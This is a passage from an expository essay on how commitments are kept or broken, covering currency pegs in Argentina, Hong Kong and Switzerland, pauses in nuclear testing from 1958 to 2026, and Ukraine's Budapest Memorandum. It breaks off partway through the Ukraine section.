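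Greece did better in May 1994, according to Flood and Kramer. The Bank of Greece was limiting the drachma's fall, though it did not have a strict peg. It spent about a quarter of its liquid reserves in one week, then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185%. Betting against the drachma became so expensive that the attack stopped.

Krugman (1999) conceded in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*: "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right". But other economists questioned whether expectations are as arbitrary as Obstfeld's model suggests. Morris and Shin (1998) assumed that each speculator has slightly different private information about the economy, and found that the model can then have only one outcome. *Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) extended that result to a wider range of cases. If these papers are right, speculators' beliefs still matter, but the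 state of the economy determines which beliefs prevail.

### Argentina's peso, 1991 to 2002

In early 1991 Argentine prices were rising by 27% a month. Argentina responded with the Convertibility Law (Congreso Nacional, *Ley 23.928, conocida como ley de Convertibilidad*, 1991). From 1 April the central bank had to sell dollars on request at 10,000 australs each and take the australs it received out of circulation. In January 1992 Argentina replaced the austral with a new peso worth 10,000 australs, or one dollar.

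The law required the central bank to hold gold and foreign currency worth at least 100% of the monetary base, defined as cash in circulation plus commercial banks' demand deposits at the central bank. This kept the central bank from printing money without reserves to back it, which is what makes the peg collapse in Krugman's model. Creditors could not seize the reserves, and the bank could use them only for the law's purposes. The law also banned contracts that adjusted prices automatically for inflation.

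However, the central bank could count the Argentine government's own dollar bonds towards the reserves, at market value. These bonds lose value when people doubt the government, which is also when people are most likely to want dollars. A strict *currency board*, which issues money only against foreign currency at a fixed rate, would not count them as reserves.

A more serious gap was that the law had no provision for backing the public's bank deposits. Depositors could withdraw their pesos and exchange them for dollars, but banks had lent out most of the money and couldn't recover it quickly. A central bank can normally create money to help banks through a run, but Argentina's had little room to do so.

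At first the law worked well. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (2004) records that monthly inflation had fallen to 2.8% by May 1991 and that growth averaged almost 6% a year from 1991 to 1998. The peg also survived a sharp recession in 1995 that followed a financial crisis in Mexico.

Then several things went wrong within months of each other. Russia defaulted in August 1998, and lenders pulled back from poorer countries. The dollar rose against the euro, and the peso rose with it. In early 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued its currency. Argentina could make its exports cheaper only by cutting wages and prices at home, but these fell far too slowly.

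| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 3.8% | −3.4% | −0.8% | −4.4% | −10.9% |
| Change in consumer prices over the year | 0.7% | −1.8% | −0.7% | −1.5% | 41.0% |
| Reserves, excluding gold ($ billion) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Public debt (share of output) | 40.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 62.2% | |

Source: IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

Argentina's output fell by about 18% over the four years from 1999 to 2002. Official surveys put unemployment at about 18% in October 2001 and above 21% in May 2002.

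Argentina's government couldn't print money to cover its deficits, so it borrowed, mostly in foreign currencies. The deficits therefore did not drain its reserves in the way Krugman's model describes, and reserves kept rising until 1999. The conflict between the budget and the peg showed up as debt, which made the peg look healthier than it was to anyone who watched only the reserves.

By late 2000 private lenders had largely stopped lending to the Argentine government. The IMF raised its commitments in stages to $22 billion. During 2001 the government announced that it would eventually tie the peso to an equal mix of dollars and euros. In the meantime it imitated the effect by paying exporters a subsidy and charging importers a duty, which amounted to a small devaluation for foreign trade only. Investors saw several of these measures as desperate or impractical, according to the IMF's Independent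 Evaluation Office. The measures also implied that the government itself thought the peso was overvalued.

Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Broad money, which consists mostly of bank deposits, shrank by almost 20% in 2001. In December the government restricted transfers abroad and froze part of people's deposits. For a few weeks people were still legally entitled to exchange a peso for a dollar, but they could not freely withdraw their pesos. The IMF withheld its next loan. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, Argentina defaulted on part of its debt, and in early January 2002 the government abandoned the peg. By the end of that year a dollar cost 3.4 pesos.

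#### What the law added

The law gave people an immediate reason to believe in the peso after years of failed promises. The peg's popularity then made it politically hard to abandon. Even the main opposition party, which won the 1999 election, campaigned on a promise to keep it.

The law also became harder for the government to abandon every year. People and firms borrowed in dollars because they trusted the rate, although many of them earned pesos, and a devaluation would multiply their debts. This discouraged successive governments from leaving the peg, but when the peg finally broke, the whole country bore the damage, which was greater than it would have been a few years earlier.

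Argentina's commitment to its peg also discouraged planning for failure. IMF staff began to study ways out of the peg in 1999 but didn't raise them with the government, partly because they feared that a leak would start a run. In 2001 the government refused to discuss alternatives, and the IMF didn't insist. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office considers the lack of a fallback plan a worse error than the decision to lend in January 2001.

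The law didn't control spending by the national government or the provinces, and it couldn't keep depositors in the banks or bind a later Congress. Its best-known rule required reserves of at least 100% of the monetary base. *Decreto N° 1599/2005* (2005), issued after the peg had ended, reversed that rule by changing a few words. Under the decree, reserves back the base "up to" 100%, and anything above that is free for other uses.

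Economists disagree about whether Argentina's peg could have survived. Some blame its collapse on the government's deficits, others on the rigid exchange rate, and others on the sudden halt in foreign lending. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office mainly blames the mismatch between the budget and the peg, and argues that surpluses in the good years would have let the government borrow to get through the recession.

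Its own figures suggest that deficits are only part of the explanation. Lithuania also had a currency board, and its peg held even though its deficit averaged 3.6% of output from 1995 to 2003, against 2.5% for Argentina from 1992 to 2001. But Lithuania's foreign debt was equal to 77% of its yearly exports, while Argentina's was 438%. Argentina earned far too few dollars for the amount it owed, so it depended on lenders to keep renewing its loans.

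### Hong Kong's dollar since 1983

Hong Kong's currency fell sharply in September 1983, while Britain and China were negotiating over the territory's future. The government responded on 17 October by pegging the currency at HK$7.80 to the US dollar. Commercial banks issue most of Hong Kong's banknotes, and they must give the Exchange Fund, the government's reserve fund, one US dollar for every HK$7.80 they issue.

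Under the current rules, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which acts as the central bank, sells US dollars to banks at HK$7.85 and buys them at HK$7.75. If investors want to take US$1 billion out of Hong Kong when the rate is 7.85, their banks buy it from the Authority, which deducts HK$7.85 billion from the banks' accounts with it. The banks now have less money to lend each other, so short-term interest rates rise. Holding Hong Kong dollars then pays better, and at some point the outflow stops. An inflow pushes interest rates down.

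The Authority doesn't have to decide to tighten, and it isn't supposed to cancel the effect by creating new money. In the terms of Krugman's model, *μ* is zero, so there is no date on which the reserves must run out. The drawback is that Hong Kong can't choose its own interest rates, even in a recession.

Speculators found a way to profit from this mechanism during the Asian financial crisis. In October 1997, heavy selling of the Hong Kong dollar briefly drove the overnight interest rate to around 280%, and share prices fell. In 1998 speculators borrowed Hong Kong dollars in advance, bet on a fall in the stock market, and then sold the currency. They would gain on the currency if the peg broke, and on their stock market bets if it held, because the selling would raise interest rates and push share prices down.

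In August 1998 the government spent about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion) buying Hong Kong shares. This hurt those who had bet on a fall, and the attack faded. Many economists criticized the government for abandoning its policy of leaving markets alone. A quieter change in September probably mattered more in the long run. The Authority made it easier for banks to borrow from it overnight against safe securities, so a moderate sale of Hong Kong dollars would no longer cause such a sharp jump in interest rates.

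Keeping the peg hurt Hong Kong's economy. Output fell by about 6% in 1998, and consumer prices then fell for more than five years. Hong Kong went through the same slow adjustment that Argentina attempted, but its government had large savings, little debt and no need to borrow abroad.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office compared Argentina with Hong Kong. Each did only about 15% of its trade with the United States, so weak trade with that country can't explain why Argentina's peg broke and Hong Kong's didn't. Argentina's reserves averaged 120% of the money issued by its central bank, while Hong Kong's averaged 472%. Foreign trade was equal to 16% of output in Argentina and 239% in Hong Kong. This probably made it easier for Hong Kong to adjust, because a given fall in wages and prices affects a much larger share of its sales.

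Hong Kong's legal promise is weaker than Argentina's was. Its constitution, the Basic Law, requires a 100% reserve behind the currency but doesn't fix the exchange rate, so the government could change the rate as a matter of policy.

The Authority has kept the band of 7.75 to 7.85 since 2005. In early May 2025 investors wanted so many Hong Kong dollars that the Authority sold about HK$129 billion to hold the rate at 7.75. Short-term interest rates dropped close to zero, which made it cheap to borrow Hong Kong dollars and buy US dollars with them. By late June the rate had reached the other edge of the band, 7.85, and over the summer the Authority bought back most of what it had sold. Its foreign reserves were above US$400 billion, so there was little doubt that it could pay for these purchases.

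Hong Kong's peg has lasted more than forty years, and the main question is whether its benefits will continue to outweigh its drawbacks. The city's economy now follows mainland China's more closely than it did in 1983, but its interest rates still follow those of the United States.

### Switzerland's floor, 2011 to 2015

Switzerland had the opposite problem from Argentina. During the euro area's debt crisis, people seeking a safe place for their money bought francs, and in August 2011 the franc almost reached parity with the euro. Swiss exporters were losing customers, and the Swiss National Bank feared falling prices. On 6 September it announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and was prepared to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities.

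The Swiss National Bank's promise to hold the franc down was believable in a way that a promise to prevent a currency from falling cannot be, because the bank had to pay out only francs, which it can create at will. Argentina had to pay out dollars to hold the peso up, and it could run short of them. Krugman's formula sets no limit for a peg that holds a currency down.

For long periods the bank maintained the floor mostly by having announced it. It bought large amounts of foreign currency in the summer of 2012, when fears for the euro were at their worst, but from then until late 2014 it bought almost none, because traders had stopped betting against the floor.

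But the Swiss National Bank kept the foreign currency it bought. Its holdings grew from about 250 billion francs at the end of 2011 to about 510 billion at the end of 2014, or roughly four-fifths of a year's Swiss output. This increased the loss it would take if the floor ended. A bank that spends 100 billion francs on euros at 1.20 francs each loses almost 17 billion if the euro then falls to 1.00 franc.

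By January 2015 traders expected the European Central Bank to start buying government bonds on a large scale, which would weaken the euro. Investors again bought francs heavily, and Swiss officials later said that holding the floor would have taken about 100 billion francs that month alone. On 15 January the Swiss National Bank dropped the floor without warning. The European Central Bank announced its bond purchases a week later.

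Three days before the Swiss bank ended the floor, its vice-chairman had called it a cornerstone of the bank's policy. It's hard to see what else he could have said. If the bank had given notice, people would have rushed to buy francs at 1.20, and the bank would have had to supply them. A promise of this kind therefore can't be ended in an orderly way, and the more firmly officials defend it in public, the more people they surprise when it ends.

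Within minutes the euro fell as low as about 0.85 francs. It finished the day near parity, with the franc worth about 20% more in euros than it had been that morning. Swiss shares lost almost 9%. Swiss watches, machines and hotel rooms suddenly became more expensive for foreign customers, and Nick Hayek, the head of the watch company Swatch, called the decision a tsunami.

Some of the worst losses fell on people outside Switzerland. More than half a million Polish households had mortgages in francs, which had once offered lower interest rates, and the amount they owed in zlotys jumped overnight. The currency broker Alpari UK went insolvent because its customers had lost more than they had deposited. A larger American broker, FXCM, needed a $300 million rescue loan. None of them had a claim against the Swiss National Bank, because it had made no agreement with them.

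The Swiss National Bank lost about 23 billion francs in 2015. This could not bankrupt it, since it can always pay debts in francs, but such a large loss is politically awkward because the bank usually shares its profits with the Swiss cantons, which also own much of it.

The bank seems to have objected to the open-ended duty to buy whatever foreign currency speculators offered, at a price it could not change, just as they were about to offer much more. The size of its holdings was probably not the real obstacle, because after 2015 it kept buying foreign currency when it thought the franc was too strong, and by the end of 2021 it held more than 900 billion francs' worth.

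Obstfeld's model fits the Swiss case better than Krugman's. The Swiss National Bank was always able to keep its promise, and broke it when it expected that keeping it would do more harm. Swiss growth slowed in 2015 but the country avoided a deep recession, so the bank may have judged the damage at home fairly well. It did not take into account the harm to people in Poland with mortgages in francs.

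The three cases separate features of a peg that usually occur together: a legal commitment, enough backing and an incentive to continue. Argentina put its promise into law but did not have enough dollars to back its banks or its debts. Hong Kong left its exchange rate to government policy but kept very large reserves, and its peg survived a recession and a determined attack. Switzerland's central bank had unlimited means to defend its peg, but each time it used them, it increased what it stood to lose by continuing.

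## Pauses in nuclear testing since 1958

A promise not to test nuclear weapons is harder to check than a currency peg, which anyone can monitor through the exchange rate. A state can explode a small bomb deep underground and deny it. Even so, the main nuclear powers now rely on *moratoria*, pauses in testing that each state declares for itself and can end when it likes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried this in 1958, and their pause lasted less than three years. Each was both a pledging party and a dependent party, because each stopped testing on the assumption that the others would too.

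### Three declarations and no treaty

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a pause. On 31 March 1958, just after a large series of tests, it said it would stop testing, provided the United States and Britain did too. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Eisenhower complained that the Soviet government had promised "in bold headlines" to stop and had added "in small type" that it might test again if the United States carried out an already announced series, which the United States then did.

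In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a test ban. In Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), issued on 22 August, the United States offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Under a treaty, it would then renew the pause each year only if an inspection system was working and the wider arms control talks were making progress. Britain made a similar offer.

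The talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union had resumed testing that autumn and continued into the first days of November, breaching the American terms for the moratorium. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, protested that the Soviet Union was testing during the negotiations. He considered the United States released from its offer but continued the pause for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing too.

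In August 1959 the United States extended its pause by two months, to the end of the year. According to the American magazine Time, Britain did the same, and the next day the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did. Time pointed out that the United States then had to either let the pause continue or accept the propaganda loss of testing first.

Some Americans thought the loss was worth accepting. Time's *the atom nuclear test debate* reports that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued that the country must not fall behind and could test underground. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that in December Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed a compromise to his colleagues. The government would privately continue the pause week by week, and publicly say that it had no present intention of testing but reserved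 the right to test.

On 29 December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced that the moratorium would end two days later. He said the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance. From January 1960, therefore, the United States had promised only to give notice before testing. It still didn't test, and neither did Britain or the Soviet Union.

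### The dispute over underground tests

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had data from only one small underground test. The United States carried out several more that October. Their readings suggested that explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so a ban would need either more seismic stations or more visits to the sites of suspicious tremors.

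Then American physicists worked out a way to cheat. If a state sets off a bomb in a large enough cavity, the blast presses less hard on the surrounding rock and sends out a weaker signal. In theory, this method, called *decoupling*, could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 30-kiloton bomb (equivalent to 30,000 tons of TNT) would look like 100 tons. A 1966 American test in a salt cavity in Mississippi achieved a factor of about 70. Digging a cavity for a large bomb would take a huge amount of work, so the method was always more practical for small tests.

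Soviet scientists disputed much of this. At the end of 1959 a joint technical group broke up without agreement, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts. The Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* summarises a telegram from the American physicist Harold Brown that month as "foolproof detection impossible, U.S. should resume testing". Both governments had reasons to prefer their own scientists' answer. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies, and the American weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing.

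In early 1960 the two sides came close to a treaty that would have banned only tests large enough for instruments to identify. They still disagreed about inspections. The United States asked for about twenty a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit planned for that month in Paris collapsed.

France exploded its first nuclear bomb, of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and had tested three more by April 1961. France had not promised to refrain from testing, but it was an ally of the United States and Britain, and Soviet officials treated its tests as a Western advantage.

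### How the Soviet Union resumed

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later, while diplomats were still meeting in Geneva. The Soviet government cited the French tests and the crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun to build the wall in August.

As Time reported it, the Soviet promise not to test lapsed once "somebody else" tested, and France had done so eighteen months before the Soviet Union resumed. But the Soviet Union had kept its pause through all four French tests, so they look more like an excuse for resuming than the cause. Soviet weapons designers had ideas they could not prove without explosions, and Khrushchev wanted to impress the West during the Berlin crisis.

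The Soviet Union carried out about 59 tests in 1961, nearly all of them in September, October and early November. Their combined yield was more than 80 megatons, or 80 million tons of TNT. One bomb, dropped over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October, yielded 50 megatons, over three thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and is still the largest explosion anyone has set off. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September and atmospheric testing the following April. In 1962 it carried out 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79, more than in any year before the pause.

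President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared for many months to resume testing. He had a political interest in saying so, but a Soviet source partly supports him. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn, and that he sent Khrushchev a note objecting. The decision was at least seven weeks old when the government announced it. Designers produced the 50-megaton bomb in the weeks after that meeting, but the Soviet Union is unlikely to have prepared for nearly sixty tests in that time. Some of the preparation probably began earlier.

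This doesn't show that the Soviet Union had been planning since 1958 to deceive the others, because a government whose main rival had declared itself free to test would want to be ready as well. The United States was also preparing. The day after Eisenhower's statement, an official, Bankhardt (1959), was drafting an answer to inquiries about how ready the country was to resume testing. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory also secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which small nuclear reactions released less energy than a pound of TNT. Los Alamos didn't count these as tests, and the definition of a test became a problem again sixty years later.

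The United States has observed a nuclear testing moratorium without inspections for more than thirty years, although President Kennedy had concluded that it should never again offer one.

### What the 1963 treaty banned

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a test ban. The United States reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed leaving out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. In 1959 Khrushchev had refused Eisenhower's suggestion to start with an atmospheric ban.

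The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as they don't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

The United States and the Soviet Union banned the kinds of nuclear test they could monitor from a distance. Aircraft can collect radioactive particles from an atmospheric test thousands of miles away, and sound from an underwater explosion travels across whole oceans, so the United States could monitor both without entering the Soviet Union. Small underground tests were harder to settle because the United States wanted to check for them on the ground and the Soviet Union would not admit enough inspectors, so the ban did not cover underground testing.

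After signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground and never tested in the atmosphere again. Fallout dropped sharply. France and China didn't sign the treaty, and France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980. The Arms Control Association, a campaigning and research group in Washington, counts just over 500 atmospheric explosions among the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions up to 2017.

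Unlike the declarations of 1958, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was legally binding, although any member could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. None of the three original members has withdrawn. The treaty lasted partly because it still allowed underground tests, which a state could use to develop new warheads. Cheating would also have been easy to detect, so it's difficult to tell how much the treaty's legal form mattered.

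### The pauses since 1990

Mikhail Gorbachev revived the idea of a complete halt in August 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own and invited the United States to join. The United States declined and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests after eighteen months.

The next attempt at a pause in testing lasted. The Soviet Union tested for the last time on 24 October 1990, at Novaya Zemlya, and Russia, its successor, has never tested. The other main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, closed in August 1991 after 456 tests there had produced a strong protest movement. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium against President George H. W. Bush's wishes. Britain, which had been using the American site in Nevada, had to stop as well. France paused in 1992, resumed in 1995 for a final series, and stopped for good in early 1996. China stopped that July.

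That September the UN General Assembly adopted the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* by 158 votes to 3. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. By August 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but it can't enter into force until all 44 named states with nuclear weapons or reactors have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's explainer *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, Russia did so to match the United States, which had announced during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification.

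Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose until the state makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. The American announcement arguably made that clear, so the United States may no longer have this duty. American law no longer prevents testing, because the 1992 act prohibited tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India did so in 1998. The American moratorium is now a unilateral commitment that a president could end, though Congress could refuse to pay for the tests.

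Other countries' tests have not ended the pauses so far. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The five older nuclear powers imposed sanctions or protested, but none tested in reply. There have been fewer than twelve tests worldwide in the past three decades.

### The dispute since October 2025

On 29 October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He said the process would begin immediately.

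It was unclear what Trump meant when he told the Pentagon to carry out nuclear tests. In *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks*, Moniz, a former energy secretary, noted that Russia had just tested new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but that neither Russia nor China had carried out an explosive test since the 1990s. He also found it odd that Trump had given the job to the Pentagon, because the Department of Energy runs nuclear tests. A few days later, the current energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But Trump continued to accuse Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

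President Putin replied on 5 November. According to AP's *Putin tells officials to submit plans for possibly resuming nuclear tests* (2025), he repeated that Russia would test only if the United States did so first, and asked his ministries for proposals. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov wanted to go further. Daily Sabah's *Putin considers nuclear test restart after Trump remarks* quotes him as calling it "advisable to prepare for full-scale nuclear tests" immediately and saying that Novaya Zemlya could host them at short notice.

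Accounts differ on whether Russia then started to prepare. *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, stresses that Putin did not order preparations and quotes his spokesman as saying that officials were only to consider whether preparing was advisable. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that the defence ministry and the state nuclear company had instructions to ready the site just in case. Both accounts could be true if the order came later.

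In early 2026 the United States made its accusation specific, alleging that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, says in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring system and other civilian networks are inconclusive. At such low yields, seismologists may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or a small earthquake.

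The argument about decoupling, or muffling nuclear tests, has also returned. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) explains that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that China is alleged to be conducting.

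In September 2026, Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian ambassador, called on nuclear states to respect their moratoria but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a resumption, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. By then, more than a year after Trump's order, none of the three countries had openly carried out a nuclear explosion.

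### Why these pauses have outlasted the first

One explanation is that the large nuclear powers have less to gain from testing than they did in 1961, when designers were still finding out what hydrogen bombs could do. Today the United States checks its warheads with computer simulations and *subcritical* experiments, which use plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American Institute of Physics reports that the Department of Energy is planning a new supercomputer for this work and building a large machine for imaging plutonium. The United States also has records from more than a thousand past tests, over half the world's total.

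This works well for the United States and fairly well for Russia, but less well for China, which tested only about 45 times and is now enlarging its arsenal. China would probably learn more from a new test than the United States would. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) likewise warned that if the United States tested, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

A second explanation is that states fear setting off tests by others. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization preparing for the treaty, told Kommersant in November 2026 that a test by any major power could start a "domino effect" that might get out of control. But this fear can't by itself explain the difference from 1961, when the Soviet Union knew the United States would respond and tested anyway because it expected to gain enough from going first.

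Going first would be harder for the United States now. In the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), Kimball estimates that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained underground tests. Congress would have to fund the work, and much of it would be visible to satellites. If Belousov is right about Novaya Zemlya, Russia could be testing long before the first American explosion. In 1961, the Soviet Union gave two days' warning and resumed atmospheric tests months before the United States did. Russia could still surprise the United States, so the American delay protects the moratorium only against a US test.

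The third explanation is that cheating has become easier to detect. The treaty's monitoring network will have 337 stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, air and sea and sample the air for radioactive particles. More than 90% of it already works. In 2006, when it was much less complete, it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of under a kiloton. Because the treaty is not in force, no state is legally required to send data, but Russia does. Floyd told Chernenko in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that all 32 Russian stations are finished, and that Russia brought the last into service in 2023, around the time it revoked its ratification.

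The network can't have caused the moratoria, because construction began only in 1997, after all five older powers had stopped testing. It has probably helped to keep them going, because each government can use it to check that the others aren't running a serious test programme. It is weak at detecting very small explosions. Members can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, though in November 2026 about 250 experts, including Russians, were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could meanwhile bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, but they haven't agreed to do so.

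The leading powers have less to gain from testing than they did in 1961, and this is probably the most important of the three because it has changed the most. The weaker incentive protects best against large tests, which are also the easiest to detect, but the present dispute is about tiny ones. If American officials believe that Russia and China already carry out such tests, testing "on an equal basis" could mean doing the same. The United States might see that as matching its rivals, while Russia, which denies testing at all, could treat it as a resumption of American testing that releases Russia from its own promise.

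## Giving up nuclear capability for promises: Ukraine and Iran

A state that pauses nuclear testing can start again if its rivals do, but Ukraine could not take back its concession in the 1990s, when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises about its security. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could largely reverse this concession because it kept the equipment and skills needed to exceed those limits again. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine in 2014, and the United States broke its promise to Iran in 2018.

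### Warheads for reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011), who took part in the later negotiations as an American diplomat, puts it at about 1,900 strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, and about 2,500 tactical ones, for use on or near a battlefield.

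The tactical weapons went to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine then slowed down because it wanted something in return for the remaining weapons. They gave it some protection, their uranium was valuable as reactor fuel, and dismantling missiles and silos would be expensive for a country whose economy was collapsing. On 14 January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a statement that dealt with all three concerns.

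Ukraine shipped the warheads to Russia while Russia shipped fuel to Ukraine. Within ten months Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to send fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the shipments and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and Ukraine had begun to receive fuel by April. Ukrainian experts could watch the Russians take the warheads apart. President Leonid Kravchuk promised in a private letter to finish the transfer by 1 June 1996, and Ukraine met that deadline. He kept the date secret because of opposition at home.

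This part of the bargain worked well, despite some delays and complaints. Each side could stop its shipments if the other fell behind, so neither had much to gain by cheating. The security promises had no such safeguard, because Ukraine would finish its part in 1996, while the other governments would have to keep their promises indefinitely.

### The six clauses of the Budapest Memorandum

On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) with it. The three powers made the first five promises, and all four signatories made the sixth:

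1. They will respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. They will not threaten or use force against its territory or political independence, and will never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows.
3. They will not use economic pressure to make Ukraine put their interests ahead of its own sovereign rights.
4. They will seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it suffers, or is threatened with, aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used".
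5. They will not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies in alliance with a nuclear state.
6. All four will consult if a question arises about these commitments.

Most of these commitments already existed. Pifer reports that US Secretary of State James Baker had agreed to offer assurances only if they repeated existing commitments. The first three clauses restated principles that the United States had accepted in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and the fifth restated a promise it had made to non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sixth, a late addition that mattered a great deal to Ukraine, only required the signatories to consult each other.

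None of the clauses requires anyone to defend Ukraine, which makes them *assurances* rather than *guarantees*. American officials used "guarantee" for commitments like the US promise to help its NATO allies if they are attacked. They used "assurance" for a promise about the signatories' own behaviour. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so before the presidents signed the January 1994 statement, American officials read into the negotiating record that "guarantee" in those languages meant "assurance" in English. The other two delegations agreed. Ukraine's negotiators knew they were not getting a commitment to defend Ukraine, because they had proposed a treaty on guarantees in July 1993 and the Americans had firmly refused.

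American officials also wanted the memorandum to be politically but not legally binding, because a treaty would have needed the Senate's consent. It's debatable whether they succeeded. The second clause refers to an "obligation", the memorandum applied as soon as it was signed, and Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014. But its legal status probably made little practical difference. The UN Charter already prohibited Russia from attacking its neighbours, and the signatories had not agreed on any penalty for breaking the memorandum.

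### What the signatories did in 2014 and 2022

In February and March 2014, after protests in Kyiv had driven out a president friendly to Moscow, Russian troops seized Crimea and Russia annexed it. Russia then stirred up and joined a war in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. These actions broke the first two clauses. President Putin suggested that the revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. By that argument, a revolution would void any country's treaties. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that the memorandum only required Russia not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but that describes only the fifth clause.

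Ukraine asked for consultations under the sixth clause of the Budapest Memorandum. The British, American and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March 2014. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and gave Ukraine money and training, but the United States did not send it anti-tank missiles until 2018. The fourth clause, a promise to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, did not apply because nobody had used nuclear weapons. It would have achieved little anyway, since Russia can veto any action by the Council.

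On 19 February 2022, with Russian forces massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the signatories and was now trying a fourth time. Five days later Russia invaded the whole country. This time the United States and Britain sent weapons and intelligence on a large scale, though from the start President Biden ruled out sending troops.

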